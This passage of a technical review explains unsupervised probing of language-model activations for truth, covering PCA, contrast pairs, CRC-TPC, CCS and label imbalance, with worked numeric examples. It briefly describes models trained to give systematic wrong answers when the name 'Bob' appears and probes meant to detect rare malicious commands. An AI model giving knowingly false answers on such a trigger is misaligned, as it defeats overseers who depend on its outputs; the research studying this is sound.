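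The selection of words also affected the clusters. Dalvi and colleagues left out grammatical words such as "the", words that occurred only once, and words that occurred more than ten times, so the most common words could not form clusters. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) used the same procedure but added the vector BERT uses to represent a whole sentence for classification, so its clusters could contain words, sentences or both.

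A set of 1,000 clusters can reflect many properties at once, but two clusters can reflect only a few of them. These results therefore show which distinctions BERT represents, but not which one would determine a two-way split of whole texts.

In *Sampling Reveals Style*, Mallavarapu and Gu (2026) held the topic nearly constant by sampling 30 responses to a single prompt. They averaged the next-to-last layer's activations over each response and computed the top two principal components of these averages. To name a component, they pushed the model's activations along it in both directions and had a second model label the difference between the resulting texts, for example as "formality" or "sarcasm".

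When Mallavarapu and Gu applied PCA to activations from Qwen3.5-4B, 72.8% of the labels matched a style control that human annotators had independently asked for. Only 35.3% matched for DeepSeek-7B-Chat, because the leading components mostly reflected the structure of the response. When they applied PCA to mpnet embeddings of the responses instead, the components mainly captured length and vocabulary, and 38.4% of the labels matched.

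This is compatible with the weak effect of length on mpnet in Liu and Shu's experiment, because they also found a length signal in mpnet lower down, in components 6 to 20. Length may have reached the top because using a single prompt removes most of the variation in topic. The labels for the activations also need some caution, since text that becomes more formal along a component may also become longer, and a single label would record only one of the two changes.

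Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) report in *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* that models' solutions to mathematics problems cluster by approach rather than by topic, the confound most people would expect to dominate a mixed collection. They had eight open models solve 3,800 problems and clustered the solutions without labels, separately for each model and source of problems. Two language models acting as judges found a specific shared approach, such as checking a finite list of cases, in 77–82% of the clusters, compared with 6–11% of groups drawn at random from other clusters. For seven of the eight models, asking for a different approach to the same problem tended to move the solution to another cluster, while rewording the problem usually did not.

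However, Goudarzi and colleagues clustered summaries of the activations rather than the activations themselves. For each part of the network, they recorded the average magnitude of the activations, and that magnitude multiplied by a measure of how sensitive the model's predictions were to the part's weights. Magnitudes contain no information about direction. In the 32-text example, every activation has a magnitude of √55, so a summary by magnitude would be the same for geography and cooking. Topic could still dominate the raw activations for the same mathematical solutions.

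### Truth in the leading components

Truth can dominate if the texts vary in little else. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) built datasets of simple statements, keeping the topic and format fixed within each dataset. The topics included which country a city is in, what Spanish words mean, and which of two numbers is larger, as in "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". They recorded the activations of three Llama 2 models, usually at the full stop. In the 13B and 70B models, true and false statements separated clearly along the top two principal components of these datasets.

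Truth may have a direction for much the same reason as sentiment. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on artificial data in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false with false. The network first memorised individual facts. Much later it learned to separate true from false along a direction, which improved its predictions of what came next. This is one way a model could come to represent truth in its activations, but it doesn't imply that the activations will vary more with truth than with other properties.

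Marks and Tegmark had to design their datasets to keep properties other than truth from dominating. For the city statements, they drew the false countries in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true statements, so that an ending such as "China" would not indicate whether a statement was true. They limited the number comparisons to numbers between 51 and 99 because, with a wider range, the top components mainly reflected the size of the numbers.

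Some confounds still affected the clusters. When Marks and Tegmark took the activation at the last word instead of the full stop, the statements sometimes clustered by that word, so those ending in "China" grouped together whether they were true or false. In the smallest model, Llama 2 7B, the number comparisons clustered by surface features such as whether the word "eighty" appeared.

The way the statements were constructed also limits how useful the result is to someone without labels. Marks and Tegmark knew which statements were true because they had written the false ones deliberately. Someone who wants to use a model to find out which claims are true doesn't have that knowledge when putting together the set of claims.

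True and false statements can separate in different directions in two datasets, even when each dataset is uniform. Marks and Tegmark combined statements about cities with negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in France". In early layers of the 13B model, the true and false negated statements separated along the same line as the original ones but in the opposite direction. The two directions were roughly perpendicular around layer 12 and aligned in later layers. For "larger than" and "smaller than" statements, the directions were opposite in the 13B model but the same in the 70B model.

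Marks and Tegmark suggest that the smaller models and earlier layers may represent something like close association. Paris and France are closely associated, so "Paris is in France" is true and "Paris is not in France" is false. If association has the greatest variance in a balanced mixture of plain and negated statements, the first principal component groups true plain statements with false negated ones, and the split agrees with truth only half the time.

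The apparent truth direction might only reflect how probable the text is. For Llama 2 70B, truth correlated with the text's probability at 0.85 in plain statements about cities but at −0.63 in negated ones. Marks and Tegmark trained probes to distinguish likely from unlikely text, and on some datasets where truth and probability conflict, these probes did worse than chance at separating true statements from false ones. So probability alone can't explain the results, although Marks and Tegmark could not rule out properties more closely tied to truth, such as being widely believed.

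They also tested whether the model used the directions. They took the difference between the average activations of true and false statements about cities, both plain and negated, and added it to the activations of false Spanish translations. This moved the 13B model's answers 85% of the way to those it gave for true translations. But the corresponding direction for likely and unlikely text moved them 70% of the way, even though it predicted truth poorly on some datasets. So a strong effect on the output isn't enough to show that a direction represents truth.

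Marks and Tegmark then tested more varied collections, including facts about companies and miscellaneous claims such as "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable". The first principal component of the statements about cities also separated true from false statements in some of these collections. But that component came from uniform data. PCA on a varied collection would find a new first component, which could reflect some other difference between the statements instead of truth.

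## What a contrast pair removes

To keep confounds out of a sample by hand, you have to know what they are. A contrast pair avoids this by comparing each text with a near-copy of itself. Take the question "Are cats mammals?" and attach each of the two possible answers:

- x+ is "Are cats mammals? Yes"
- x− is "Are cats mammals? No"

The two texts have the same topic, tone and words, except for the last word. They differ in the answer label and in whether the attached answer is correct. If we subtract the activation of x− from that of x+, whatever the texts have in common should cancel, including properties nobody thought to check. We can write both texts without knowing which answer is correct.

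Burns and colleagues used contrast pairs to search for truth in a model's activations. A pair can use any two mutually exclusive answers, so a film review can end in "positive" in one text and "negative" in the other. The activation has to come from the answer or a later position, because in a GPT-type model the two texts have identical activations at every token before the answer.

### From word pairs to question pairs

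The idea comes from work on word vectors. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) studied pairs of words whose definitions differ mainly in gender, such as "she" and "he". The positions of other words along the difference between these two vectors reflected stereotypes as well as definitions. Among occupations, "homemaker" and "nurse" lay furthest toward "she", and "maestro" and "skipper" furthest toward "he". Bolukbasi and colleagues also used PCA to combine ten such pairs into a single gender direction.

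Bolukbasi and colleagues knew which word in each pair was the female one, so they could subtract in the same order every time, and the differences had gender in common. With "Are cats mammals?", we know which text ends in "Yes" but not which text is correct. If we always subtract "No" from "Yes", the differences have the answer label in common, while correctness shifts them one way for some questions and the opposite way for others. We therefore have to discard the common part, which Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted, and look at what varies.

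### Subtraction in the 32-text example

The 32 invented texts form 16 pairs, since each question appears once with "Yes" and once with "No". Take a long, cheerful geography question whose correct answer is "Yes". With the coordinates in the order topic, label, length, sentiment, truth, its activations are

x+ = (5, 4, 3, 2, 1)
x− = (5, −4, 3, 2, −1)
x+ − x− = (0, 8, 0, 0, 2)

For a short, gloomy cooking question whose correct answer is "No", they are

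x+ = (−5, 4, −3, −2, −1)
x− = (−5, −4, −3, −2, 1)
x+ − x− = (0, 8, 0, 0, −2)

Topic, length and sentiment made up 69% of the original variance, but they cancel in the pair differences. The label differs by 8 within each pair, four times the size of the difference due to truth. Because the label difference is the same in every pair, centring removes it. The mean of the x+ activations is (0, 4, 0, 0, 0) and the mean of the x− activations is (0, −4, 0, 0, 0). Once we subtract each mean from its own group, every pair difference is either (0, 0, 0, 0, 2) or (0, 0, 0, 0, −2).

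Truth now has a variance of 4 and accounts for 100% of the total, up from 1.8%. PCA returns the truth axis, and k-means separates the questions whose correct answer is "Yes" from those whose correct answer is "No". The clusters are groups of questions rather than texts, because every pair contains one correct and one incorrect text.

Subtraction also reduces the effect of random noise. With a standard deviation of 0.25 on each coordinate, correct and incorrect texts were eight standard deviations apart. In the pair differences, the two groups are 4 units apart instead of 2, while the standard deviation of independent noise rises only to 0.35, so the separation increases to about 11 standard deviations. Subtraction cancels any noise that affects both texts equally.

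The example works this well because of how we set it up. Length adds 3 to a long text whether the text ends in "Yes" or "No". If a model represented length differently after the two answers, some of its effect would remain, as the effect of the irrelevant words did in Laurito and colleagues' film reviews. The label gap is the same for every question, and only label and truth change within a pair. "Yes" is correct for exactly half of the questions, which matters a great deal for centring.

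### Clustering the pair differences

Burns and colleagues call their simplest method Contrastive Representation Clustering by top principal component, or CRC-TPC. It has five steps:

1. Write each question i with both answers and record the activations xᵢ⁺ and xᵢ⁻.
2. Compute the means μ⁺ and μ⁻ of the two groups, and centre: x̃ᵢ⁺ = xᵢ⁺ − μ⁺ and x̃ᵢ⁻ = xᵢ⁻ − μ⁻.
3. Subtract: dᵢ = x̃ᵢ⁺ − x̃ᵢ⁻.
4. Find the direction w of length 1 along which the differences dᵢ have the greatest variance.
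5. Put question i in one group if w·dᵢ is positive and in the other if it is negative.

PCA already subtracts the mean of its data, so the second step changes nothing here, but it matters for other methods that use the same pairs.

Burns and colleagues had a reservation about using variance. One could stretch the activations along some direction and shrink the next layer's weights to match, and the network would behave exactly as before, yet PCA might return a different component. Their alternative, bimodal salience search, looks for a direction along which the differences form two clumps. It minimises

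(variance of the negative scores + variance of the positive scores) / variance of all scores

where the score of a question is the position of its pair difference along the direction. Stretching the direction leaves this ratio unchanged. It is 0 for two perfectly tight clumps on either side of zero, 0.5 for scores spread evenly around zero, and about 0.73 for a bell curve.

### Contrast-Consistent Search

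CCS doesn't cluster the differences. It trains a probe on the centred activations themselves, using the fact that "Yes" and "No" cannot both be correct. The probe p has the same form as one trained with labels, with a weight vector θ and an offset b. For each pair, the loss is

[p(x̃⁺) + p(x̃⁻) − 1]² + min{p(x̃⁺), p(x̃⁻)}²

A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything would satisfy the first term, consistency. The second term, confidence, penalises that probe because neither of its two probabilities is close to zero. A probe that outputs 0 for everything would satisfy the confidence term but not the consistency term. Burns and colleagues chose this loss because they expected few features other than truth to be consistent in this way.

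In the 32-text example, a probe with a large weight on the truth axis has a loss near 0. A probe that outputs 0.5 throughout has a loss of 0.25. A probe with a large weight on topic gives both texts in a geography pair a probability near 1 and both texts in a cooking pair a probability near 0. It has a consistency loss of 1 on every pair and a confidence loss of 1 on half of them, for an average of 1.5. The topic probe has the highest loss of the three because both texts in a pair have the same topic, even though topic has 25 times the variance of truth in these activations.

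Centring is essential for CCS. Without it, a probe could put all its weight on the answer label, giving every "Yes" text a probability near 1 and every "No" text a probability near 0. Its loss would be almost zero, but its outputs would contain no information about any question. After centring, the label coordinate is zero in every text of the example, so the probe can't use it to distinguish "Yes" texts from "No" texts.

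The analyst trains the probe by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts θ and b by small amounts to lower the loss. The result can depend on the starting values, so Burns and colleagues trained ten probes per dataset and kept the one with the lowest loss, a choice that needs no labels. To answer a question, they averaged the probability that "Yes" is correct and the probability that "No" is incorrect:

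p(question) = ½[p(x̃⁺) + 1 − p(x̃⁻)]

Questions above 0.5 go into one group and questions below 0.5 into the other.

### Which group is which

None of these methods determines which group contains the questions whose correct answer is "Yes". In CRC-TPC, the data has the same variance along w and −w. In CCS, reversing the signs of θ and b turns every probability p into 1 − p, which leaves the loss unchanged if the two probabilities in each pair sum to one.

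Burns and colleagues computed the accuracy for both assignments and reported the higher one, so a split that matches the correct answers 30% of the time counts as 70% accurate. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) points out that researchers train CCS probes without labels but evaluate them with labels. Someone who wanted to use the answers would still have to choose between the two assignments.

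Burns and colleagues suggest a logical test that could, in principle, show which group contains the true statements. Suppose "Cats are mammals" and "Lima is the capital of Chile" fall into different groups. If the groups separate true statements from false ones, one of these two is false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement, and the group it falls into is the false one. The test requires that the model represent the truth of compound statements and that the groups represent truth.

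A few labels are a more practical solution. If a split is 71% accurate, checking it against one question with a known answer gives the right assignment 71% of the time. Taking the majority over eleven such questions raises this to about 93%. The labels have to be reliable, but they only need to settle a choice between two options.

### How accurate the answers are

Burns and colleagues tested the methods on six models and ten datasets, which covered the sentiment of reviews, the topics of news articles, story endings, yes-no questions and everyday reasoning. As a baseline, they used calibrated zero-shot answers. They compared the probabilities the model gave to the two answers and shifted the threshold until each answer came out half the time. As a ceiling, they trained a linear probe with labels. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent.

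| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CRC-TPC | Bimodal search | CCS | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 65.7 | 63.6 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 77.0 | 77.9 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 60.8 | 61.9 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 68.3 | 67.4 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 78.8 | 80.0 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| Mean | 67.2 | 70.1 | 70.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |

The means leave out the sixth model, T0, because it had trained on nine of the ten datasets.

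CCS beat the calibrated baseline by 4 points on average but scored 12.5 points below the probe trained with labels. The activations therefore contained a much better direction than the one CCS found. The gap was widest for RoBERTa and for GPT-J, the only GPT-type model in the study, where all three unlabelled methods scored near 61%.

The direction did transfer to other datasets. When Burns and colleagues trained CCS on Amazon product reviews and applied it to the other tasks, its average accuracy was 71.8%, slightly higher than when they trained it on each task separately. So CCS cannot simply be learning which label is more often correct in a particular dataset.

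They also tried to make the models give wrong answers by starting each prompt with several absurd ones, such as a human life expectancy of 10 years. This lowered UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. But a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so the odd format of the prompt may have lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy, rather than the false answers. The result therefore doesn't establish that CCS recovers a model's knowledge even when its output is false.

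In later tests, the results depended heavily on the task. With Llama 2 7B, Schouten and Bloem got 98–100% from both CCS and CRC-TPC on simple statements about numbers, translations and cities, using the activation at the answer. On two datasets of everyday reasoning and inference, both methods were typically close to chance. On a third, CCS ranged from 49% to 90% across 30 random starts, with a median of 86%, while CRC-TPC, which has no random start, scored 77%.

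CCS also does worse than newer methods that use no labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* compared it with a method that searches for logically consistent answers that the model can predict from one another. CCS scored 67% against the newer method's 77% on solutions to maths problems, 63% against 91% on questions about common misconceptions, and 53% against 68% on judging chatbot replies. The CCS figures were the best over all layers and both choices of which group to label true, which gave CCS an advantage.

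### How much of the work the pairs do

CRC-TPC has no consistency loss, yet its average accuracy in Burns and colleagues' test was only 1.1 points below that of CCS. Its gain over the 50% expected from guessing was 95% of CCS's gain. Bimodal search did equally well. The most natural explanation is that most of the gain comes from the contrast pairs, and that almost any standard method will find roughly the same direction once an analyst has centred and subtracted them.

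This comparison lacks a control, since Burns and colleagues did not report results for clustering the same activations without pairing them. Some indirect evidence comes from EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models. While trying to improve on CCS in 2023, its team found that scoring both texts of a pair and taking the difference was often necessary for good performance, even after training.

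The similar results are also less of a coincidence than they look. Choose any direction, and let X and Y be the positions of x̃⁺ and x̃⁻ along it. After centring, both have a mean of zero, so the variance that CRC-TPC maximises is

Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

where E stands for the average over all pairs. The first two terms are large when the scores lie far from zero, which corresponds to confidence in CCS. The last term adds to the total when X and Y have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. CRC-TPC therefore rewards much the same things as CCS without anyone having designed it to. The centred 32-text example shows how the terms combine.

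| Property | E[X²] + E[Y²] | −2E[XY] | Variance of the differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 50 | −50 | 0 |
| Answer label | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Length | 18 | −18 | 0 |
| Sentiment | 8 | −8 | 0 |
| Truth | 2 | +2 | 4 |

Topic scores highest on confidence, but the consistency term cancels all of it. This cancellation has to be nearly perfect. If a property has variance V in both groups of texts and a correlation of ρ between x+ and x−, its variance in the differences is 2V(1 − ρ). For topic, a correlation of 0.9 would leave 50 × 0.1 = 5, more than truth's 4, so the first principal component would be topic again.

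Something like this may have happened when Schouten and Bloem took activations from the full stop after the answer instead of from the answer itself. On three datasets, CRC-TPC dropped to roughly chance while CCS still did well.

| Dataset | CRC-TPC at the answer | CRC-TPC at the full stop | CCS at the full stop (median) | Best component at the full stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | 100% | 56% | 92% | Fourth (94%) |
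| Cities | 99% | 51% | 98% | Second (97%) |
| Amazon reviews | 94% | 53% | 93% | Second (92%) |

Truth was still among the leading components of the differences, but something else varied more. Schouten and Bloem think CRC-TPC probably found a direction with high overall variance, but they did not identify what it represented. When they dropped the two confidence terms and looked for the direction with the largest −2E[XY], accuracy at the full stop recovered to 93%, 99% and 93%. In the example with imperfect cancellation, topic would score −45 on this measure and truth would score +2.

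EleutherAI's results suggest the opposite. Its team used models trained to make systematic errors when the prompt contained the name "Bob" and to answer truthfully when it contained "Alice". They fitted probes on easy questions with "Alice" and tested them on harder questions with "Bob". They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Averaged over all layers, the consistency term made the probes worse and the variance term made them better, which surprised the team. The best combinations reached an AUROC of 0.648, compared with 0.611 for CRC-TPC.

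These differences are small, and the two studies tested their probes differently. Schouten and Bloem tested theirs on the kind of statement they had fitted it to, while EleutherAI tested whether its probe carried over to prompts where the model had learned to give wrong answers. Neither result shows which part of the formula matters more in general. Both studies used contrast pairs, and the choice of formula mattered most where subtraction had left a stronger signal than truth in the activation differences.

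### How centring can erase the target

The example assumed that "Yes" is correct for half of the questions. Suppose instead that it is correct for a share q of them. Before centring, the truth coordinate of the pair difference is +2 for those questions and −2 for the rest, with a mean of 4q − 2. Centring subtracts this mean along with the label gap, leaving 4(1 − q) where "Yes" is correct and −4q where "No" is. The variance is then

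16q(1 − q)

| Share of "Yes" answers that are correct | Truth coordinate if "Yes" is correct | Truth coordinate if "No" is correct | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | −3.6 | 1.44 |
| 1 | 0 | (no such questions) | 0 |

When "Yes" is the correct answer in every pair, ending in "Yes" and being correct coincide throughout the sample. Centring removes both, leaving a difference of zero in every pair, so no method that works on the centred activations can recover truth.

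A 90–10 split between correct and incorrect "Yes" answers reduces truth's variance by nearly two-thirds compared with a balanced sample, so a confound that cancels imperfectly is more likely to become the first component. If sentiment had left a variance of 2 in the differences, truth would be the first component in a balanced sample, but sentiment would replace it once more than about 85% of the "Yes" answers were correct.

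The boundary between the groups is also in the wrong place. Even if PCA finds the truth axis, the large group now lies only 0.4 from the boundary at zero. With noise of 0.35 on the differences, about 13% of that group would fall on the wrong side, and overall accuracy would be 88%, which is worse than answering "Yes" to everything. The two groups are still 4 units apart, so k-means, which puts the boundary halfway between the group means, would separate them almost perfectly along this axis. This is an easy fix for the boundary, but the lost variance is harder to recover.

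Angsten and Hays (2023) noticed the problem while trying to replicate Burns and colleagues' results, which all came from datasets with balanced labels. In *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, they took some of the same models and datasets and made the labels increasingly unbalanced by removing questions with one of the two answers. CCS became considerably worse from a split of about 20–80 on film reviews, and from about 10–90 on a dataset about whether one sentence implies another. On some datasets, CCS held up surprisingly well. On film reviews, both accuracy and AUROC fell. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a misplaced boundary alone cannot explain the decline.

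They argue that a method that needs balanced labels is not truly unsupervised, because checking the balance requires labels. They worry about questions such as whether a proposed plan would be catastrophic for humanity, where the correct answer should almost always be "No".

Canavan and colleagues tested this more recently with Llama 3.1 8B on solutions to school maths problems. Each pair consisted of a question about whether a solution was correct, answered once with "Yes" and once with "No". When all the training solutions were correct, CCS and CRC-TPC ranked new solutions significantly worse than after balanced training, as the formula predicts. When all the training solutions were incorrect, both methods did as well as after balanced training, or better. The formula predicts equally poor results in both cases, because the variance is zero at both q = 0 and q = 1.

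Canavan and colleagues call the result surprising and do not explain it. The model's activations may represent degrees of truth, whereas the example allows only two values. Suppose blatant errors give a difference of −3 along the truth axis, subtle errors −1, and correct solutions always +2. A training set of correct solutions would have no variance along this axis, but one split evenly between blatant and subtle errors would have a variance of 1, so PCA could still find the axis and use it to rank correct solutions above incorrect ones. This would require incorrect solutions to vary more than correct ones. That is plausible because there are many ways to be wrong, but the experiment did not test it.

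Canavan and colleagues also used sequences of computer commands, some safe and some malicious. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, the only method to exceed an AUROC of 0.75 was a probe trained with labels on the unrelated task of comparing numbers. That probe reached 0.87 with the 70B version of Llama 3.1 but only 0.67 with the 8B version, where CCS had reached 0.75 after balanced training. Detecting rare malicious behaviour is one of the main intended uses of such methods, and most of the examples available for it would be safe.

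An analyst can sometimes balance the answers without knowing them. If a question lists two options, putting them in random order makes "choice 1" correct about half the time. Burns and colleagues did this for their topic datasets. For the plans, an analyst could ask "Is this plan dangerous?" about half of them and "Is this plan safe?" about the other half. But if nearly every plan is safe, "Yes" is correct almost exactly when the question contains the word "safe". The two clusters would then match the correct answers and the wording of the questions equally well, and the analyst could not tell from the sample which of them the direction represents.

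## Properties that change along with the target inside a pair

Subtracting the two activations in a pair cancels only what the two texts have in common. "Yes" and "No" work well as endings because each is one short word, and because the difference between them is much the same for every question, so centring removes most of it. Free-text answers vary more. For example, the question "Why did the guests leave early?" could be paired with the answers "The host insulted them" and "They wanted to enjoy the sunset on the walk home". These differ in length, tone and plausibility, and the pair difference contains all of these along with truth. Plausibility is especially hard to separate from truth because the two are so similar, yet a popular misconception can sound more likely than the correct answer.

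Centring can't remove these differences because their sign changes from question to question. If the first answer is the longer one in half of the pairs and the shorter one in the other half, the average difference in length is zero, so subtracting it leaves every pair unchanged.

### Two texts with different sentiments

In the 32-text example, sentiment belonged to the question, so both texts in a pair had the same value and it cancelled. Suppose instead that the answer sets the tone, and that each text is cheerful (+2) or gloomy (−2) independently of its partner. The sentiment difference is then 4 in a quarter of the pairs, −4 in another quarter and 0 in the remaining half, which gives a variance of

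¼ × 4² + ¼ × 4² + ½ × 0² = 8

Truth still has a variance of 4, compared with 8 for sentiment, so PCA returns the sentiment axis. Half of the pairs lie at zero on this axis, where noise determines which group they join, and the split agrees with truth only half the time. K-means does no better, because its best split separates the quarter of the pairs at −4 (or the quarter at +4) from the rest. This reduces the average squared error by 5.3, while a split by truth reduces it by 4.

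The problem is worse if the two texts in a pair always have opposite sentiments. Every pair then has a sentiment difference of 4 or −4, so the variance is 16, four times that of truth. If a share r of the pairs have opposite sentiments and the rest have matching ones, the variance is 16r, and sentiment becomes the first component once r exceeds one quarter.

As with topic, a chance correlation can make the problem hard to notice. If the more negative answer is wrong in 70% of the pairs, splitting the answers by sentiment gives 70% accuracy.

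### Why consistency has to be relative

CCS, which trains a probe to be consistent and confident, also has this problem. It does not look for variance directly, but Schouten and Bloem showed with their film reviews that its confidence term pulls the probe toward high-variance directions. They also explained why CCS needs that term.

Burns and colleagues included the confidence term in CCS to rule out a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything. A probe does this if its weights are all zero or if they point in a direction along which the training activations do not vary, which is easy to find when there are fewer texts than dimensions. Schouten and Bloem prevented both by fixing the length of the weight vector at 1 and removing directions without variation. They then trained probes on consistency alone, which averaged 58–74% on five datasets where CCS scored 87–100%. Probes trained on confidence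 alone averaged 81–100%. These results suggest that the confidence term does more than rule out the 0.5 probe.

Consistency is too easy to achieve. It requires x+ and x− to lie equally far from zero on opposite sides, so that their positions along the probe's direction sum to zero, but the sum is also close to zero when both positions are tiny. Suppose the truth coordinate in our example has noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, and both texts in a pair share a value of +0.01 or −0.01 on a sixth axis. The sum of the two positions then has a variance of 0.125 along the truth axis and 0.0004 along the sixth. By this measure, the sixth axis is about 300 times as consistent as the truth axis, although its value never changes within a pair.

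The confidence term steers the probe away from such directions, but only by favouring large positions. Schouten and Bloem argue that the sum should instead be small relative to how much the activations vary along the direction. Dividing the variance of the sum by the combined variance of the two texts gives a ratio between 0, which is perfect consistency, and 2, which is the worst possible value. Truth scores 0.06 and the sixth axis scores 2, so this measure clearly favours truth.

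### Searching for what reverses

As before, let X and Y be the positions of the centred x+ and x− along some direction. The same idea works with differences in place of sums, and Schouten and Bloem tried two versions of it. One, already mentioned, subtracts the variance that the texts had before pairing:

Var(X − Y) − (E[X²] + E[Y²]) = −2E[XY]

The other divides by it:

Var(X − Y) / (E[X²] + E[Y²])

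Both scores are high for a property that takes opposite values in the two texts and low for a property that takes the same value in both. Starting from sums gives the same directions in reverse order, because the subtraction then yields +2E[XY].

Finding the best direction is an eigenproblem, as it is in PCA. For the subtracted version, let K be the average over all pairs of the matrix x̃⁺(x̃⁻)ᵀ, which contains every product of a coordinate of x+ with a coordinate of x−. The task is to solve

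−(K + Kᵀ)w = λw

A solution w, called an eigenvector, is a direction that the matrix only stretches or flips. The factor λ is its eigenvalue, which here equals the score −2E[XY] along w. A standard routine returns all the directions at once, ranked by score, so unlike in CCS, the result does not depend on a random starting point.

The table compares these scores with the variance that CRC-TPC uses, for three ways in which sentiment might behave.

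| Property | Variance of the differences | Subtracted score | Divided score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic, same in both texts | 0 | −50 | 0 |
| Length, same in both texts | 0 | −18 | 0 |
| Sentiment, same in both texts | 0 | −8 | 0 |
| Sentiment, independent | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Sentiment, always opposite | 16 | 8 | 2 |
| Truth | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Relative contrast ranks truth first in the independent case. Sentiment has twice the variance of truth in the differences, but it reverses as often as it stays the same, so its score after subtraction is zero. The method also tolerates more pairs with opposite sentiment. If the share of such pairs is r, sentiment scores 16r − 8, which exceeds truth's score of 2 only when r is above 62.5%, compared with 25% for PCA.

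This requires enough pairs, because two independent properties can be correlated by chance in a small sample. A correlation of −0.25 between the sentiments of the two texts is enough to raise the score to 2, equal to truth's score. Chance correlations of that size are common with 16 pairs, but with 400 pairs a typical chance correlation is about 0.05 in either direction, which gives a score of 0.4.

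Neither version helps when the sentiments in a pair are always opposite, because sentiment and truth then both reverse in every pair and, without labels, can be told apart only by their size. The subtracted score is 8 for sentiment and 2 for truth. The divided score is equal for the two until noise is added, which favours the larger property. With noise of standard deviation 0.25 on each coordinate, sentiment scores 1.98 and truth 1.94. CCS has the same difficulty, because a probe on the sentiment axis is as consistent as one on the truth axis and can more easily reach high confidence.

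Schouten and Bloem tested both versions on layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, using nine datasets. Where CCS gave the same accuracy from every random start, the new scores matched it almost exactly. The clearest gains over CRC-TPC came at the full stop, including the rise from 53% to 93% on Amazon reviews described earlier. CRC-TPC could have failed there because of a shared property that cancelled imperfectly or a property that varied independently in the two texts, since neither kind consistently reverses between them.

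The new scores did not fix the method on harder datasets. On SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the subtracted score gave 82% and the divided score 73%, compared with a median of 86% for CCS. On RTE, a similar task, both gave 50%.

### How many properties reverse

Even when the top direction is wrong, the eigenvalues can show, without labeled data, that two properties reverse within the pairs. In our example, pairs that differ only in label and truth give eigenvalues of 2, 0, −8, −18 and −50, and the single positive value corresponds to truth. If the texts also have opposite sentiments, the eigenvalues are 8, 2, 0, −18 and −50, with a second positive value because sentiment reverses too.

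Schouten and Bloem propose using the eigenvalues this way to check whether a set of pairs isolates one property. For Amazon review activations taken at the answer, the first eigenvalue was much larger than the rest. For SNLI, the eigenvalues declined gradually. The flatter the eigenvalues were, the more the accuracy of CCS varied between random starts.

COPA (Choice of Plausible Alternatives), a dataset about everyday causes and effects, fell in between, with two eigenvalues that stood out. A typical prompt says that a bar closed, offers "It was crowded" and "It was 3 AM" as possible causes, and ends in "choice 1" or "choice 2". CCS had a median accuracy of 55% on these pairs but reached 68% from its best random start, which suggests that the model did represent the right answer somewhere.

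To find out what the top direction represented, Schouten and Bloem read the pairs whose two activations lay furthest apart along it. In one, about a host serving dinner, the option "His guests went hungry" was at 3.2 and "His guests were gracious" was at −2.3. In another, a scientist who "fabricated her data" was at 3.9 and one who "validated her theory" was at −2.9. Pairs whose options were equally neutral, such as a car accelerating or a car door opening, stayed close to zero. The direction seemed to track whether the chosen option was a bad event or a good one, and it predicted the right answer only 53% of the time. The second direction predicted it 70% of the time, slightly better than the best CCS probe.

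The bad event is also the less plausible one in many of these examples, but a few count against the idea that the direction represents implausibility and is therefore a truth direction after all. "I burnt my dinner" explains a smoke alarm going off better than "I lit a candle", and "The man stalked her" explains a restraining order better than "The man called her". Both better explanations were on the same side as the hungry guests. This is an informal reading of some extreme cases, as Schouten and Bloem did not measure sentiment across the whole dataset and compare it with the direction.

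In COPA, both texts in a pair contain both options in full and differ only in the final "1" or "2", so comparing their wording would show no difference in tone. But by the last token, the activation seems to contain information about the option that the number refers to, and the two options often differ in tone. An analyst therefore can't establish that a pair is free of confounds by looking at the texts alone.

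COPA is not the only dataset where a lower component did better than the first. The table shows how accurately each of the first five components of the pair differences predicted the right answer from the activation at the answer.

| Dataset | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 94% | 47% | 51% | 50% | 54% |
| SNLI | 77% | 59% | 77% | 60% | 56% |
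| COPA | 54% | 71% | 52% | 60% | 50% |
| RTE | 49% | 68% | 60% | 53% | 58% |

Picking the best component from such a table requires labels, and the best of five will look somewhat better than it is. Reading the extreme pairs, as Schouten and Bloem did, requires judgement rather than labels, and it works only if a reader can recognise the property.

A single large eigenvalue doesn't guarantee that the direction represents truth, either. If sentiment had a size of 20 instead of 2 and always reversed, its eigenvalue would be 800. Truth's eigenvalue of 2 would look like background, and the pairs would appear to isolate one property. A property that always changes in step with truth would not produce a second eigenvalue, because the two would merge into a single direction.

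Experimenters can also make several properties reverse on purpose. For each city in a dataset, Schouten and Bloem took four statements, which named the right or the wrong country, with or without a "not", and formed all six possible pairs. The top direction separated true statements from false ones. The second depended on whether the city and the country belonged together, regardless of the "not", much like the association that Marks and Tegmark suspected in smaller models. The third separated negated statements from plain ones. All three directions were perpendicular to one another. Because Schouten and Bloem knew which properties they had varied, they could check each direction against them.

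### Labelled pairs and steering vectors

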